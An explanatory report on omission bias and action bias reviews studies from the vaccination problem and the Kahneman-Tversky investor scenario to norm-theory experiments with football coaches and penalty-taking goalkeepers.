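# Action bias and omission bias: when people prefer doing something to doing nothing

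## What the two biases are

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action, or to judge it less harshly. Action bias is the tendency to act when doing nothing would work as well or better. The two biases favor opposite choices, and psychologists and economists have found evidence of both.

The best-known example of omission bias is vaccination. In a problem that the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, a child may die of flu if unvaccinated, or of the vaccine's side effects if vaccinated. Many people chose not to vaccinate. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) reports that later studies found the same preference even when the vaccine was slightly safer. SciTechDaily's *Action Bias* (2022), a popular summary of the research, illustrates action bias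 with a doctor who orders a battery of tests for minor, unexplained symptoms instead of scheduling a follow-up appointment to see whether they have changed.

A preference for acting or for holding back is a bias when people choose an option because it is an act or an omission, even though the consequences are equal or favour the other option. It is not a bias when a patient refuses an operation because surgery is dangerous, or when a doctor orders a test because the result will decide the treatment. Experimenters therefore write problems in which the outcomes are equal, or in which the less popular option is slightly better, and see whether people still tend to prefer acting or not acting.

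This test is based on consequences, a standard not everyone accepts. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die will not agree that it is a mistake to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. The objection is weaker for choices like the one about the vaccine, where the person who declines it accepts a greater risk for the child.

### Regret, blame and choice

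Studies in this field measure three different things:

- expected regret: how bad people think a decision-maker will feel about an outcome, or how bad they would feel themselves
- blame or moral judgment: how wrong people think the behaviour was, and how much responsibility they assign, meaning how far they see the person as the cause of the outcome and answerable for it
- choice: what people do, or say they would do, when the decision is theirs.

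Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others, is part of the situation, not one of the responses that researchers record.

The terminology has made the three easy to confuse. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* that researchers have used "omission bias" both for the finding that people regret actions more than inactions and for differences in how people judge the morality and intention of acts and omissions. This report uses "omission bias" for preferences and moral judgments. It uses "action effect" for the finding about regret, which is that people think a bad outcome causes more regret when it follows an action than when it follows inaction.

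A result on one measure does not establish the same result on the others, and people can expect one person to feel more regret but another to receive more blame. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) asked 138 respondents about two drivers who had each given a ride to a hitch-hiker and been robbed. Mr. Jones almost never picked up hitch-hikers, while Mr. Smith frequently did. 88% expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77% expected other people to criticise Smith more severely. Kahneman and Miller concluded that regret cannot simply be other people's blame turned inward. Both drivers acted, so the result is not evidence for either bias.

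The same split appears when people compare an act directly with an omission. In a story by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants a rival to eat food that will make him ill, and either recommends it or keeps silent while the rival orders it. People judge recommending the food to be more immoral, but Feldman and colleagues report that a later study found more regret for keeping silent. They attribute this to the player wanting the harm to happen, whereas a parent deciding about a vaccine is trying to avoid it.

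### The two investors

The action effect goes back to a short scenario that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982. One investor, Mr. Paul, has shares in company A. At some point in the last twelve months he thought about exchanging them for shares in company B, but he kept them, and he has just learned that the exchange would have made him $1,200 richer. The other, Mr. George, used to have shares in company B and exchanged them for shares in company A within the same twelve months. He has just learned that leaving his money in B would have made him $1,200 richer. Kahneman and Tversky asked respondents which man feels greater regret.

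Both men now own shares in company A, and both would have $1,200 more if they had owned shares in company B instead. They differ only in how they came to own A. Kahneman and Miller report that 92% of 138 respondents named George, who switched, and 8% named Paul.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is based on counterfactuals, the imagined alternatives to what happened. George can easily think "if only I had kept the shares", because he only has to remove something he did. Paul has to imagine doing something he never did, which people find harder. Kahneman and Miller made this part of norm theory, which explains how the alternatives an event brings to mind determine whether it seems normal or abnormal. The original theory left the word "normal" vague. *What is normal* (Feldman, 2019) therefore separates three senses in which a behaviour can be normal, based on the degree to which it fits past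 habit, the expectations of the situation or what other people do.

Researchers have replicated the finding many times and in several cultures, and Feldman counts it among the strongest effects in research on regret. But Zeelenberg and colleagues found the reverse, which they named the inaction effect, when an earlier bad outcome had given people a reason to act.

The 92% figure shows only how many respondents expected one fictional man to feel worse than the other. It doesn't measure how respondents would feel themselves, or how strong they thought the difference was, since they had to pick one man even if they saw only a tiny difference. They also weren't asked to assign blame or decide whether to switch shares. Feldman and colleagues suggest that investors in this position would prefer to stay put, but they infer this from omission bias in general, and the 1982 question did not test it.

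Records of actual trading are a reason for caution about that inference. SciTechDaily reports an analysis by the finance researchers Brad Barber and Terrance Odean of trades at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The customers who traded the most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. They traded far too often, and transaction costs accounted for much of the shortfall. These customers may have been unusually confident, and nobody asked them what they expected to regret, so the figures do not refute the action effect, but they do show that a widely shared belief about who will feel worse need not keep people from trading.

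Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What You See is What You Regret* that the wording of the story determines whether readers see Paul as having done nothing. Paul could also be described as regretting his active choice to stay with company A, and George as regretting his failure to stay with company B.

In Petrova and colleagues' own experiments, every participant acted. They played a roulette-style game, betting one cent on one of 36 numbers. After each loss they rated, from 0 to 100, how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one. Regret about not choosing the winning number was higher, by about 16 points in an experiment with 52 participants and about 11 points in another with 98. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that asking both questions side by side may have made people think harder about what might have been.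 The game also compares two descriptions of a single decision, whereas the 1982 scenario compares two people, so it does not refute the original result. It is still a useful warning that one decision can produce both kinds of regret, depending on which part of it a person has in mind.

### Patt and Zeckhauser's environmental choices

*Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000), by the environmental scientist Anthony Patt and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, did much to popularize the term "action bias." They observe that people tend to prefer action, often for good reasons. Action bias arises when people carry this preference into areas where those reasons do not apply.

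SciTechDaily lists the reasons they had in mind: quick action probably helped early humans survive, people who act tend to get more recognition than people who don't, and acting is a way to learn what works. On this definition, people show the bias only when they act with nothing to learn and no credit to gain, so trying something in order to learn from it doesn't count.

Patt and Zeckhauser looked for action bias by surveying students and members of the public about hypothetical decisions. These involved air and water pollution, resource conservation and the donation of endangered species to a zoo. In the central problem, respondents could either improve one site or keep another from getting worse.

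Suppose two lakes need help and only one can get it. The north lake scores 50 for water quality and would rise to 60 with help, but will stay at 50 without it. The south lake scores 60 and would stay at 60 with help, but will fall to 50 without it. Whichever lake gets the help, one ends at 60 and the other at 50, so someone who cares only about the state of the lakes has no reason to prefer either plan.

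Respondents chose to foster improvement over preventing deterioration, although the wording made it arbitrary which site would improve and which would hold its level. Patt and Zeckhauser also observed what they call strong action bias, in which people chose to bring about gains even though they had to impose losses to get them. They explain the pattern by a liking for affecting outcomes when gains are possible, apart from any wish to impress an employer or a voter. According to SciTechDaily, the bias was even stronger when respondents decided for other people.

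These results concern choice, which the investor scenario did not measure, although the choices were hypothetical. The central problem also does not fit the usual definition of action bias well, because helping either site is an action. Respondents were choosing between an action that produces a visible change and one that keeps things as they are, rather than between acting and doing nothing. Strong action bias is closer to the usual meaning, because people accepted a loss they could have avoided in order to intervene.

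### What counts as an action

George acted in the sense that he changed course, replacing one decision with another. The doctor who orders unnecessary tests acts in the sense of doing something rather than nothing, and need not have an earlier decision to reverse. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior*, a laboratory study of generosity, uses this second sense when it defines a commission as implementing an outcome by taking an action, and an omission as allowing an outcome by being inactive. Popular accounts of action bias mix the two senses. SciTechDaily's examples include both the doctor and a shopper who keeps changing queues, which is a change of course. Discussions of action bias also cite goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when staying in the centre might serve them better, which is a case of doing something rather than nothing.

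Two other ideas overlap with these. The status quo is the state of affairs before the decision, and the default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which drew partly on university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes, described the status quo alternative as doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision. According to *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, Ritov and Baron objected that this description contains two claims, that people like the current state and that they are reluctant to take the action that would change it.

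The four ideas are easy to confuse because they coincide in most everyday decisions. They differ in cases such as organ donation. Where the law enrols everyone who does not object, an unregistered person who stays silent becomes a donor. That person has done nothing and accepted the default, but has still left the status quo.

| Behaviour | Does something | Reverses an earlier decision | Leaves the status quo | Leaves the default |
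|---|---|---|---|---|
| George switches his shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unregistered person stays silent and becomes a donor | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same person files an objection | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A patient stops taking a daily tablet | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The investor scenario is hard to interpret because George did all four things in his row at once. We can't tell from the 92% which of them made respondents expect more regret, and only later experiments separated defaults from action. Labelling an option as the action can also affect choices. Feldman and colleagues describe a study in which people decided whether to put more resources into a failing project. Both continuing and withdrawing can count as action, and participants leaned towards whichever option the researchers had presented that way.

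These distinctions remove some of the apparent conflict between the two biases. The investor scenario measured expected regret about a change of course that had already turned out badly, while Patt and Zeckhauser measured choices about improvements still to come. But a conflict remains even if we compare only choices. People decline a vaccine that is slightly safer than the disease, yet they also impose losses to obtain a gain when they could have left things alone. This leaves the question of how the situations in which people hold back differ from those in which they act.

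## The view that harm done by acting counts for more

Jonathan Baron, Ilana Ritov and their colleagues argue that people treat harm they cause directly as worse than harm they let happen, and that this misleads them when consequences are what matter. They accept that the distinction often makes sense. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, point out that someone who fails to prevent harm may not have known about it, while someone who acts to cause harm usually has worse motives and goes to more trouble. They think people go wrong when they keep applying the distinction where these differences are missing. They compare this to a student who learns to find the area of a parallelogram by multiplying base by height and then uses the same rule on a trapezoid.

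Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. By this definition, a person can be biased without admitting it, even after careful thought. They argue that philosophers who reject this standard ultimately rely on intuitions about particular cases, which can also be biased. They concede that people might make better moral judgments overall by sticking to the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to weigh consequences each time, though they think this is unlikely.

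### The tennis player

In their first experiment, 57 students read about John West, a club tennis player about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final that pays $20,000 to the winner and $10,000 to the loser. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. He hopes a stomach ache will keep Lendl awake. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Lendl has chosen. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing, although he realises a warning would have changed Lendl's mind. In a third, Lendl orders Italian dressing and John talks him out of it.

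Lendl falls ill and John wins in all three endings, and the story states John's motive before the endings diverge. Spranca and colleagues showed every student all the endings side by side, so that nobody would read a stronger wish to do harm into the versions where John speaks. If a student still justified a difference by pointing to John's intentions, the researchers counted that student as making no distinction.

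The students rated John's behaviour from 0 (not immoral at all) to -100. Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a companion story, a witness wants to protect a fellow townsman after a traffic accident, and either lies to the police or tells them nothing. 39 students (68%) judged the lie worse, and none judged silence worse. Among students who rated acting and silence differently, the average gap was about 28 points, but for five of them it was a single point.

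Of the 26 students who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that John did more to cause the outcome when he spoke, and that this was a good reason for their ratings. One wrote that a silent John "doesn't plant the seed" but "just lets it grow". Other students argued that Lendl should have asked about the ingredients, or that the witness had a right to mind her own business. Spranca and colleagues think this everyday sense of "cause" is the wrong one for moral decisions. They argue that the relevant question is whether a different choice by John would have changed the outcome, and it would have, whether he spoke or kept silent.

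In a follow-up, Spranca and colleagues made it clearer that John's intention was the same whether he acted or not. John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself, so John says nothing. Of 36 people, 33 said that John's intention was the same as when he makes the recommendation. Ten of those 33 thought the recommendation was more immoral, and none thought the silence was. A difference in perceived intention therefore cannot explain the whole effect. But only 30% showed the effect, less than half the earlier figure. Spranca and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to other changes they made, which were leaving out the outcome and asking the question differently. They acknowledge that most people in most of their experiments drew no distinction between acts and omissions.

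Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the original experiment with 313 American participants recruited online. Each participant read only one ending of each story, because critics had suggested that the bias might appear only when people compare an act and an omission directly. Participants still judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful omission, by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers are spread) in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act.

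However, the new design did not guard against differences in perceived intent, as the original experiment had. Participants thought the harm was more intentional when the person acted, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations, so some of the difference in moral judgment may come from that belief. Jamison and colleagues also found that people judged acts to be more causal, but they measured this by asking whether John understood that his behaviour would affect Lendl. That question is closer to foresight than to causation, so the students' own explanations from 1991 remain the better evidence that causation matters.

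### Refusing a safer vaccine

Judging John more harshly for speaking makes no one worse off, but omission bias does harm when people accept a worse outcome to avoid acting. Far fewer people do this in some experiments. In another study by Spranca and colleagues, 48 people considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but carried a 15% risk of its own. Each person rated both options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Most people chose the safer option, but in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) they rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the researchers swapped the two risks, only 3 of 144 (2%) favoured the more dangerous treatment.

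Ritov and Baron found much more reluctance in their 1990 vaccination problem. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises the results. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and had to name the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants named a limit well below 9 in 10,000. Among these participants the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

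Suppose the vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000. If 10,000 families all refuse it, 10 children die instead of 5, which is one more death for every 2,000 children left unvaccinated. For a single child, refusing doubles the risk of death, from 0.05% to 0.1%. A parent who tolerates at most 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 would accept this vaccine but refuse one that killed 6, although refusing would mean 4 more deaths in 10,000. Such a parent in effect counts one death from the vaccine as heavily as two from the disease. A parent who accepts no risk from the vaccine would refuse even one that killed 1 child in 10,000, although refusing would mean 9 more deaths.

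Baron and Ritov also report that participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. In the ordinary version, the vaccine may kill a child who would have survived the epidemic. Baron and Ritov suggest that people treat vaccine deaths as a loss and prevented flu deaths as a separate gain, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. When the children the vaccine kills would have died anyway, there is no loss to set against the gain. This explanation cannot account for the people who would accept no risk from the vaccine, unless they gave the prevented deaths no weight.

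The 1990 paper *Reluctance to Vaccinate* also reports that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that the vaccine was dangerous only to a particular "risk group", even though the overall risk was the same. No test was available to show whether a child belonged to the group.

Some evidence also comes from real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. These readers had been following a public controversy, so they may not resemble other parents. The correlation also does not show that the bias caused the resistance, since parents who already distrusted the vaccine might have answered the hypothetical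 questions more cautiously.

#### Connolly and Reb's objection

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that earlier research had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not necessarily be a bias. Much of their criticism concerned measurement. Ritov and Baron had asked people for the highest death rate they would accept, which requires weighing one small probability against another. Jamison and colleagues explain the objection that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might be easier to answer and more accurate. Some people may also refuse to consider any option that could kill a child, in which case the number they give is little evidence of how they compare acts with omissions.

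Connolly and Reb asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate. When the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. A general omission bias should produce a majority against the vaccine. Two further experiments found problems with the earlier measures that could have made it look as if most people opposed vaccination. People's intentions depended more on the regret they expected to feel if their choice turned out badly than on a general preference for action or inaction. The wish to avoid regret led some people to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

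Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) with new data that showed omission bias under what they considered appropriate methods. They also argued that the bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people show it. This is a good answer for public health, because a disease can keep spreading when a minority of parents refuse vaccination. But with this argument they give up the stronger claim that people in general would rather not vaccinate. The tennis experiment does not support that claim either. It avoids the difficult numerical question, but it measures how people judge someone else, while Connolly and Reb were objecting to studies of what people choose.

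Their finding about regret is less damaging than it may look. A parent may expect to feel worse after a death from the vaccine because the parent would have caused it. Ideas about causation could then affect the decision through regret, even if the parent never mentions acts or omissions.

### Is it the act or the abnormality?

Robert Prentice and Jonathan Koehler, of the University of Texas at Austin, raised a different problem. Acting usually changes the normal state of affairs, and doing nothing usually preserves it. So in most studies, people who seem to object to an act might be objecting to something abnormal. *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2003) gives the example of euthanasia. Americans judged a doctor more harshly for active than for passive euthanasia, but active euthanasia was also the less accepted practice in the United States. Prentice and Koehler suggest that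 the result might differ in a society where active euthanasia was the norm.

Prentice and Koehler tested this with 211 students acting as jurors in a malpractice case. A woman with colon cancer had died, and three credible experts testified that a different treatment would have given her a normal, cancer-free life. After reviewing her test results, the doctor had switched her treatment in some versions and kept it the same in others. Prentice and Koehler separately varied whether the final treatment was conventional or unconventional, so switching could be the normal choice and keeping the same treatment the abnormal one.

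In a second experiment, 92 mock jurors considered a financial adviser whose client had inherited shares worth $1 million. The adviser either replaced the shares or kept them, and the client ended up with either conventional or unconventional stocks. Within a year the portfolio had fallen to $300,000. The table gives the percentage of individual jurors who found the adviser negligent.

| What the professional did | Unconventional result | Conventional result |
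|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched treatment | 68% | 48% |
| Doctor kept treatment | 62% | 50% |
| Adviser replaced the shares | 68% | 45% |
| Adviser kept the shares | 57% | 48% |

Jurors were more likely to find negligence when the treatment or the stocks were unconventional. Whether the professional had switched mattered very little. 58% of jurors found the doctor negligent for switching and 56% for not switching, and for the adviser the figures were 57% and 52%. Neither difference was statistically significant. After the malpractice jurors deliberated in small groups, 76% of juries decided against the doctor who gave the unconventional treatment, and 50% against the doctor who gave the conventional one. Individual jurors were also more likely to say that the doctor who gave the unconventional treatment had caused the death.

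These effects of normality are large, but the experiments are a weak test of omission bias. The doctor who kept the treatment was still treating the patient, and the adviser who kept the shares was still managing the portfolio. The versions differed in whether the professional changed course, and in every version the complaint was that a better option had been available. If people object mainly to causing harm directly, they have little reason to judge the two doctors differently, because the one who switched did not poison a patient who would otherwise have lived.

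The legal setting also favoured normality. Negligence means falling short of the care a competent professional would take, and departing from customary practice is some evidence of negligence. A juror who held the unconventional treatment against the doctor may therefore have been applying the law rather than showing a bias. Prentice and Koehler's samples were also too small to rule out a modest omission bias. With roughly a hundred jurors on each side, the 2-point difference in the malpractice case has a margin of error of about 13 points. The two researchers caution that their results do not make omission bias unimportant.

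In their 2004 reply, Baron and Ritov reported finding both omission bias and normality bias, but the normality bias was small and could not explain the omission bias. They also concluded that omission bias depends largely on the difference between direct and indirect causation, rather than between action and inaction as such. People varied a great deal, and some showed an action bias instead.

Spranca and colleagues had already collected similar evidence. In one of their stories, a soldier wants to avoid receiving a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. He either fails to turn an antenna that is already pointing the wrong way, or blocks the antenna with his body and fails to move. Both are omissions, but in the first case the message would have been lost even if he had not been there. Fourteen of 27 people thought it worse to block the antenna, and nobody thought the opposite.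 Another story compared two acts that send a neighbour's parked car down a hill. Nine people thought it worse to push the car than to remove a rock from the path of a car with faulty brakes, and again nobody thought the opposite.

Action still plays some role beyond causation, however. Of the 27 people, 18 thought it worse to move the rock away than to fail to put one in the car's path, although the faulty brakes contributed in both cases. But moving the rock also contributes more directly, so this comparison cannot fully separate action from causation.

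Baron and Ritov's reply refutes the claim that omission bias is only a preference for what is normal. It also redefines the bias as an objection to causing harm directly. If that is right, people should excuse some harmful acts that work through a long chain of other causes, and condemn some omissions, such as the soldier's refusal to step aside. "Omission bias" is then a label for a pattern that appears because acts usually cause harm more directly than omissions do. Normality may still matter in court, where Prentice and Koehler found its effects and where jurors judge people who already had a duty to help.

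### The average across studies

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples in 13 articles and found an average effect of g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Here g is the difference between the average responses to acts and to omissions, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

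To see what 0.45 means, suppose we pick at random one person who judged a harmful act and another who judged an equally harmful omission. If the answers follow a bell curve, the person judging the act will be harsher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. At the ends of the confidence interval, the figure would be about 54% and 71%. The estimated average bias is moderate, but the true average could be quite small or fairly large.

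The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. *The omission strategy*, a paper on why people choose omissions, argues that judging and choosing are separate phenomena, which fits this result.

Tests found mixed evidence of publication bias, which makes the published average too high because journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect than studies that find nothing. The estimate has changed considerably during the project. An earlier summary by Yeung, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also covered 21 samples from 13 articles but gave an average of 0.80, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on how analysts select and combine results. For decisions, where the effect is weaker, the true average could be small.

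## The view that people avoid departing from what is normal

Norm theory offers a different explanation of why people hold back. Kahneman and Miller argue that people expect George to regret switching his shares because leaving an investment alone is normal. If they are right, the extra regret comes from departing from the norm rather than from acting itself, and it should disappear or reverse where acting is normal.

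According to the theory, when something happens, people think of ways it could have gone differently. These alternatives come to mind more easily when the event was abnormal, because people can mentally replace the unusual part with the usual one. The more easily they can imagine an alternative, the stronger their emotion about what happened.

*Norm theory and the action-effect* (Feldman and Albarracín, 2017) illustrates this with a choice of road. Suppose a woman who always drives home along the main road takes the coast road one evening, and another driver crashes into her. She can easily think, "If only I had gone the usual way." If the same crash had happened on the main road, no alternative would be so obvious. The theory predicts more regret after the crash on the coast road, even if both roads were equally dangerous.

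*Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combined 48 studies in which something bad happens after a person either follows a routine or departs from it. In the 35 studies where participants judged one behaviour at a time, they reacted more strongly to the departure than to the routine (g = 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.79). In the 13 where they saw both behaviours side by side, as in the hitch-hiker question, the effect was larger (g = 1.98). Fillon and colleagues think the side-by-side studies exaggerate the effect, because people rarely compare two such cases directly in everyday life.

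The evidence for the steps in between is weaker. Fillon and colleagues found that departures from routine had a smaller effect on imagined alternatives (0.39) than on regret and similar feelings (0.66). If imagined alternatives alone produced the regret, the first effect should be at least as large as the second. But only five experiments measured imagined alternatives, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Exceptions to strict routines also did not produce a larger effect than exceptions to loose habits, although they should be more abnormal.

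Fillon and colleagues also found a larger effect when the exception was a failure to act. Someone who usually acts but for once does not seems to have more to regret than the theory's critics might expect if acting were always more regrettable.

### Two football coaches

Zeelenberg and colleagues reasoned that most people would consider it normal to act after a bad result. Consumers mostly switch brands after a bad experience, and a common rule in sport is never to change a winning team. Leaving a team unchanged after a defeat should therefore be unusual, and a coach who does so and loses again should feel more regret than one who makes changes and loses again.

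In their first experiment, 165 students at Leiden University read about two coaches. One fielded three new players, the other kept the same team, and both lost 3–0. Some students learned that both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, others learned that both had won it 4–0, and the rest learned nothing about it. All then chose which coach would feel more regret.

With no earlier result, 41 students expected more regret from the coach who changed his team and 14 from the coach who kept it. After a win, the split was 50 to 5. After a loss it reversed, with 18 choosing the coach who made changes and 37 the one who didn't. Zeelenberg and colleagues repeated the question in two later experiments, and across all three, 90 of the 130 students who read about an earlier loss (69%) expected more regret from the coach who did nothing.

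Their second experiment tested whether responsibility explains the reversal. Seventy-five students used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how responsible each coach was for the latest defeat, and then how much he would regret his decision.

| Earlier match | Responsibility, changed team | Responsibility, kept team | Regret, changed team | Regret, kept team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
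| No information | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Compared with no information about earlier results, an earlier loss lowered expected regret by 2 points for the coach who made changes and raised it by 0.8 for the coach who made none. Most of the reversal therefore came from students excusing the coach who had tried something.

An earlier defeat should matter less if it gives the coach no reason to change his team. In the third experiment, 100 students read about two amateur coaches whose teams had lost heavily in a tournament and then lost again. When the earlier defeat was to another amateur team, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who kept the same team. When it was to a leading professional team, the inaction effect disappeared, and the students split 27 to 23.

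That only partly fits the theory. If a defeat by professionals carried no information, the students should have answered like those who heard nothing about an earlier match, most of whom expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. Even an excusable defeat seems to have made changing the team look more reasonable.

The fourth experiment, with 150 students, compared regret with disappointment. After an earlier loss, 32 of 50 students expected the coach who did nothing to feel more regret, but 37 of 50 expected the coach who made changes to feel more disappointment. Most students thought that the coach who made changes had higher hopes of winning, so losing would disappoint him more. Researchers who ask only who "feels worse" may therefore mix regret with disappointment, even though people can expect one to be stronger after inaction and the other after action.

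### Responsibility, reasons or normality?

Zeelenberg and colleagues concluded that people feel more responsible for abnormal choices and therefore regret them more. They supported this with mediation analysis, in which researchers check whether an effect shrinks when they statistically control for a possible intermediate cause. In the second experiment, the link between the earlier result and regret fell from 0.59 to almost zero when they controlled for responsibility.

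This does not prove that responsibility causes regret, because the researchers varied the earlier result but only measured responsibility. Students who expected one coach to feel more regret may have inferred that he was more to blame, or their general impression of which coach made the worse decision may have shaped both answers. The students also rated responsibility first, which may have encouraged them to give matching answers about regret.

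When students were given no earlier result, they held the two coaches equally responsible but still leaned towards more regret for the one who made changes, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the fourth experiment, responsibility explained only part of the action effect. Something other than responsibility may therefore cause at least some of it.

Zeelenberg and colleagues also never measured whether students thought it was normal to change a losing team. A 4–0 defeat is a reason to try something new, so students may have thought that the coach who did nothing had made a bad decision. In a related theory, Connolly and Zeelenberg propose that people regret decisions they cannot justify. The coach experiments cannot separate the effect of a choice being hard to justify from the effect of its being unusual.

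The students also predicted the feelings of invented people, and they usually had to pick one coach. Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?* reports that most people in comparable studies say both characters feel the same when given that option. Surveys of real life have not found the action effect either. When people recalled their regrets from the past week, they regretted actions and inactions about equally. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that people know the reasons for their own choices, and so find actions and inactions equally easy to defend, but did not test this.

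No one seems to have directly replicated the coach experiments. The closest work is Feldman's, which reused the two coaches in three experiments but added information about their habits or the society they lived in.

### Norms and habits

Feldman and Albarracín changed what was normal without giving anyone a better reason to act. In their first experiment, 76 Americans read a version of the investor scenario in which Paul and George work for the same firm. When the firm preferred caution, 88% expected George, who switched, to feel more regret than Paul. The figure was 72% when there was no information about the firm and 56% when the firm preferred action.

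In a second experiment with 154 people, the norm was what colleagues at the firm valued and did. The corresponding figures were 87%, 71% and 48%. The last figure is nearly an even split, although Feldman and Albarracín describe the result as a reversal.

In their third experiment, 116 people rated from 0 to 6 how much they themselves would regret a bad investment decision if they lived in an active or a passive society. In the passive society, participants expected to regret switching far more than staying (5.46 against 2.30). In the active society, they expected to regret staying slightly more than switching (4.89 against 4.16), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). In a fourth experiment, with 329 people, norms set by the investors' family weakened the action effect but did not reverse it.

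Social norms alone can therefore remove most or all of the action effect, but these experiments do not show that norms reverse it. One reason may be that the descriptions did not convince everyone. In the first experiment, 48% of the people who read about the firm that preferred action still thought it would rate Paul, who did not switch, as the better broker. Among everyone in that experiment who thought the firm preferred switching, only 35% expected George to feel more regret. This is a reversal of the action effect, but it compares people by what they believed rather than by the version they happened to receive, and people with different beliefs may have differed in other ways.

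These experiments also count against explanations based on responsibility and justification. In the second experiment, changing the norm altered expected regret but had no significant effect on which man people held more responsible (77% chose George overall). Whether the men decided deliberately or by tossing a coin made no significant difference to regret. In the family experiment, norms changed regret without significantly changing how justified people thought either decision was. Responsibility may still matter after a bad result, as in the story of the coaches, but normality does not seem to affect regret only through responsibility.

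Feldman then combined social norms with the other two senses of normality, past habit and the expectations of the situation. In the largest experiment, 403 Americans read about the two coaches. Versions of the story differed in whether the coaches had usually changed their teams or kept them, whether they lived in an active or a passive society, and whether they had lost or won their last match. Participants rated which coach would feel more regret, from 1 (definitely the one who kept his team) to 6 (definitely the one who changed it), so ratings below 3.5 indicate an inaction effect.

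| What favoured changing the team | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.96 |
| Social norms only | 4.02 |
| Earlier loss only | 3.78 |
| Habit only | 3.64 |
| Earlier loss and habit | 3.42 |
| Earlier loss and social norms | 3.35 |
| Habit and social norms | 2.46 |
| All three | 2.08 |

Each sense of normality weakened the action effect, and the three together clearly reversed it. With about 50 people reading each version, the four ratings between 3.35 and 3.78 are too close to the midpoint to show an effect in either direction. An earlier loss did not produce an inaction effect when habit and social norms favoured keeping the team, which suggests that an earlier loss has less influence when other expectations favour inaction. This does not contradict Zeelenberg and colleagues, because their students knew nothing about the coaches' habits.

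Feldman also asked who would feel more joy if both teams had won. Normality had little or no effect on the answers. This is hard to explain with norm theory, because an unusual decision should be just as easy to imagine undoing after a win as after a loss. Normality may matter for regret because people use it to decide whether someone made a mistake, and after a win there is no mistake to look for.

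The theory has less support in studies of choices. According to Feldman and Albarracín, Baron and Ritov varied which treatment was standard, while Reb and Connolly varied what people close to the decision-maker would do about a vaccine. Neither pair found that this changed people's bias toward acting or not acting. Feldman and Albarracín suggest that people already had strong views about whether vaccination was normal, which a sentence in an experiment could not change. But the results also fit Baron and Ritov's argument, in reply to Prentice and Koehler, that a preference for normal behaviour cannot explain omission bias.

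### Goalkeepers and basketball coaches

Football goalkeepers, who usually dive to one side when facing a penalty kick, provide some evidence from real decisions. Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) argued that goalkeepers dive because people expect it of them, so conceding a goal feels worse after standing still than after diving. Feldman and Albarracín report that 25 of the surveyed goalkeepers saw diving as the norm and 7 did not. They consider the data only partly supportive, and the study had no comparison group whose role called for inaction.

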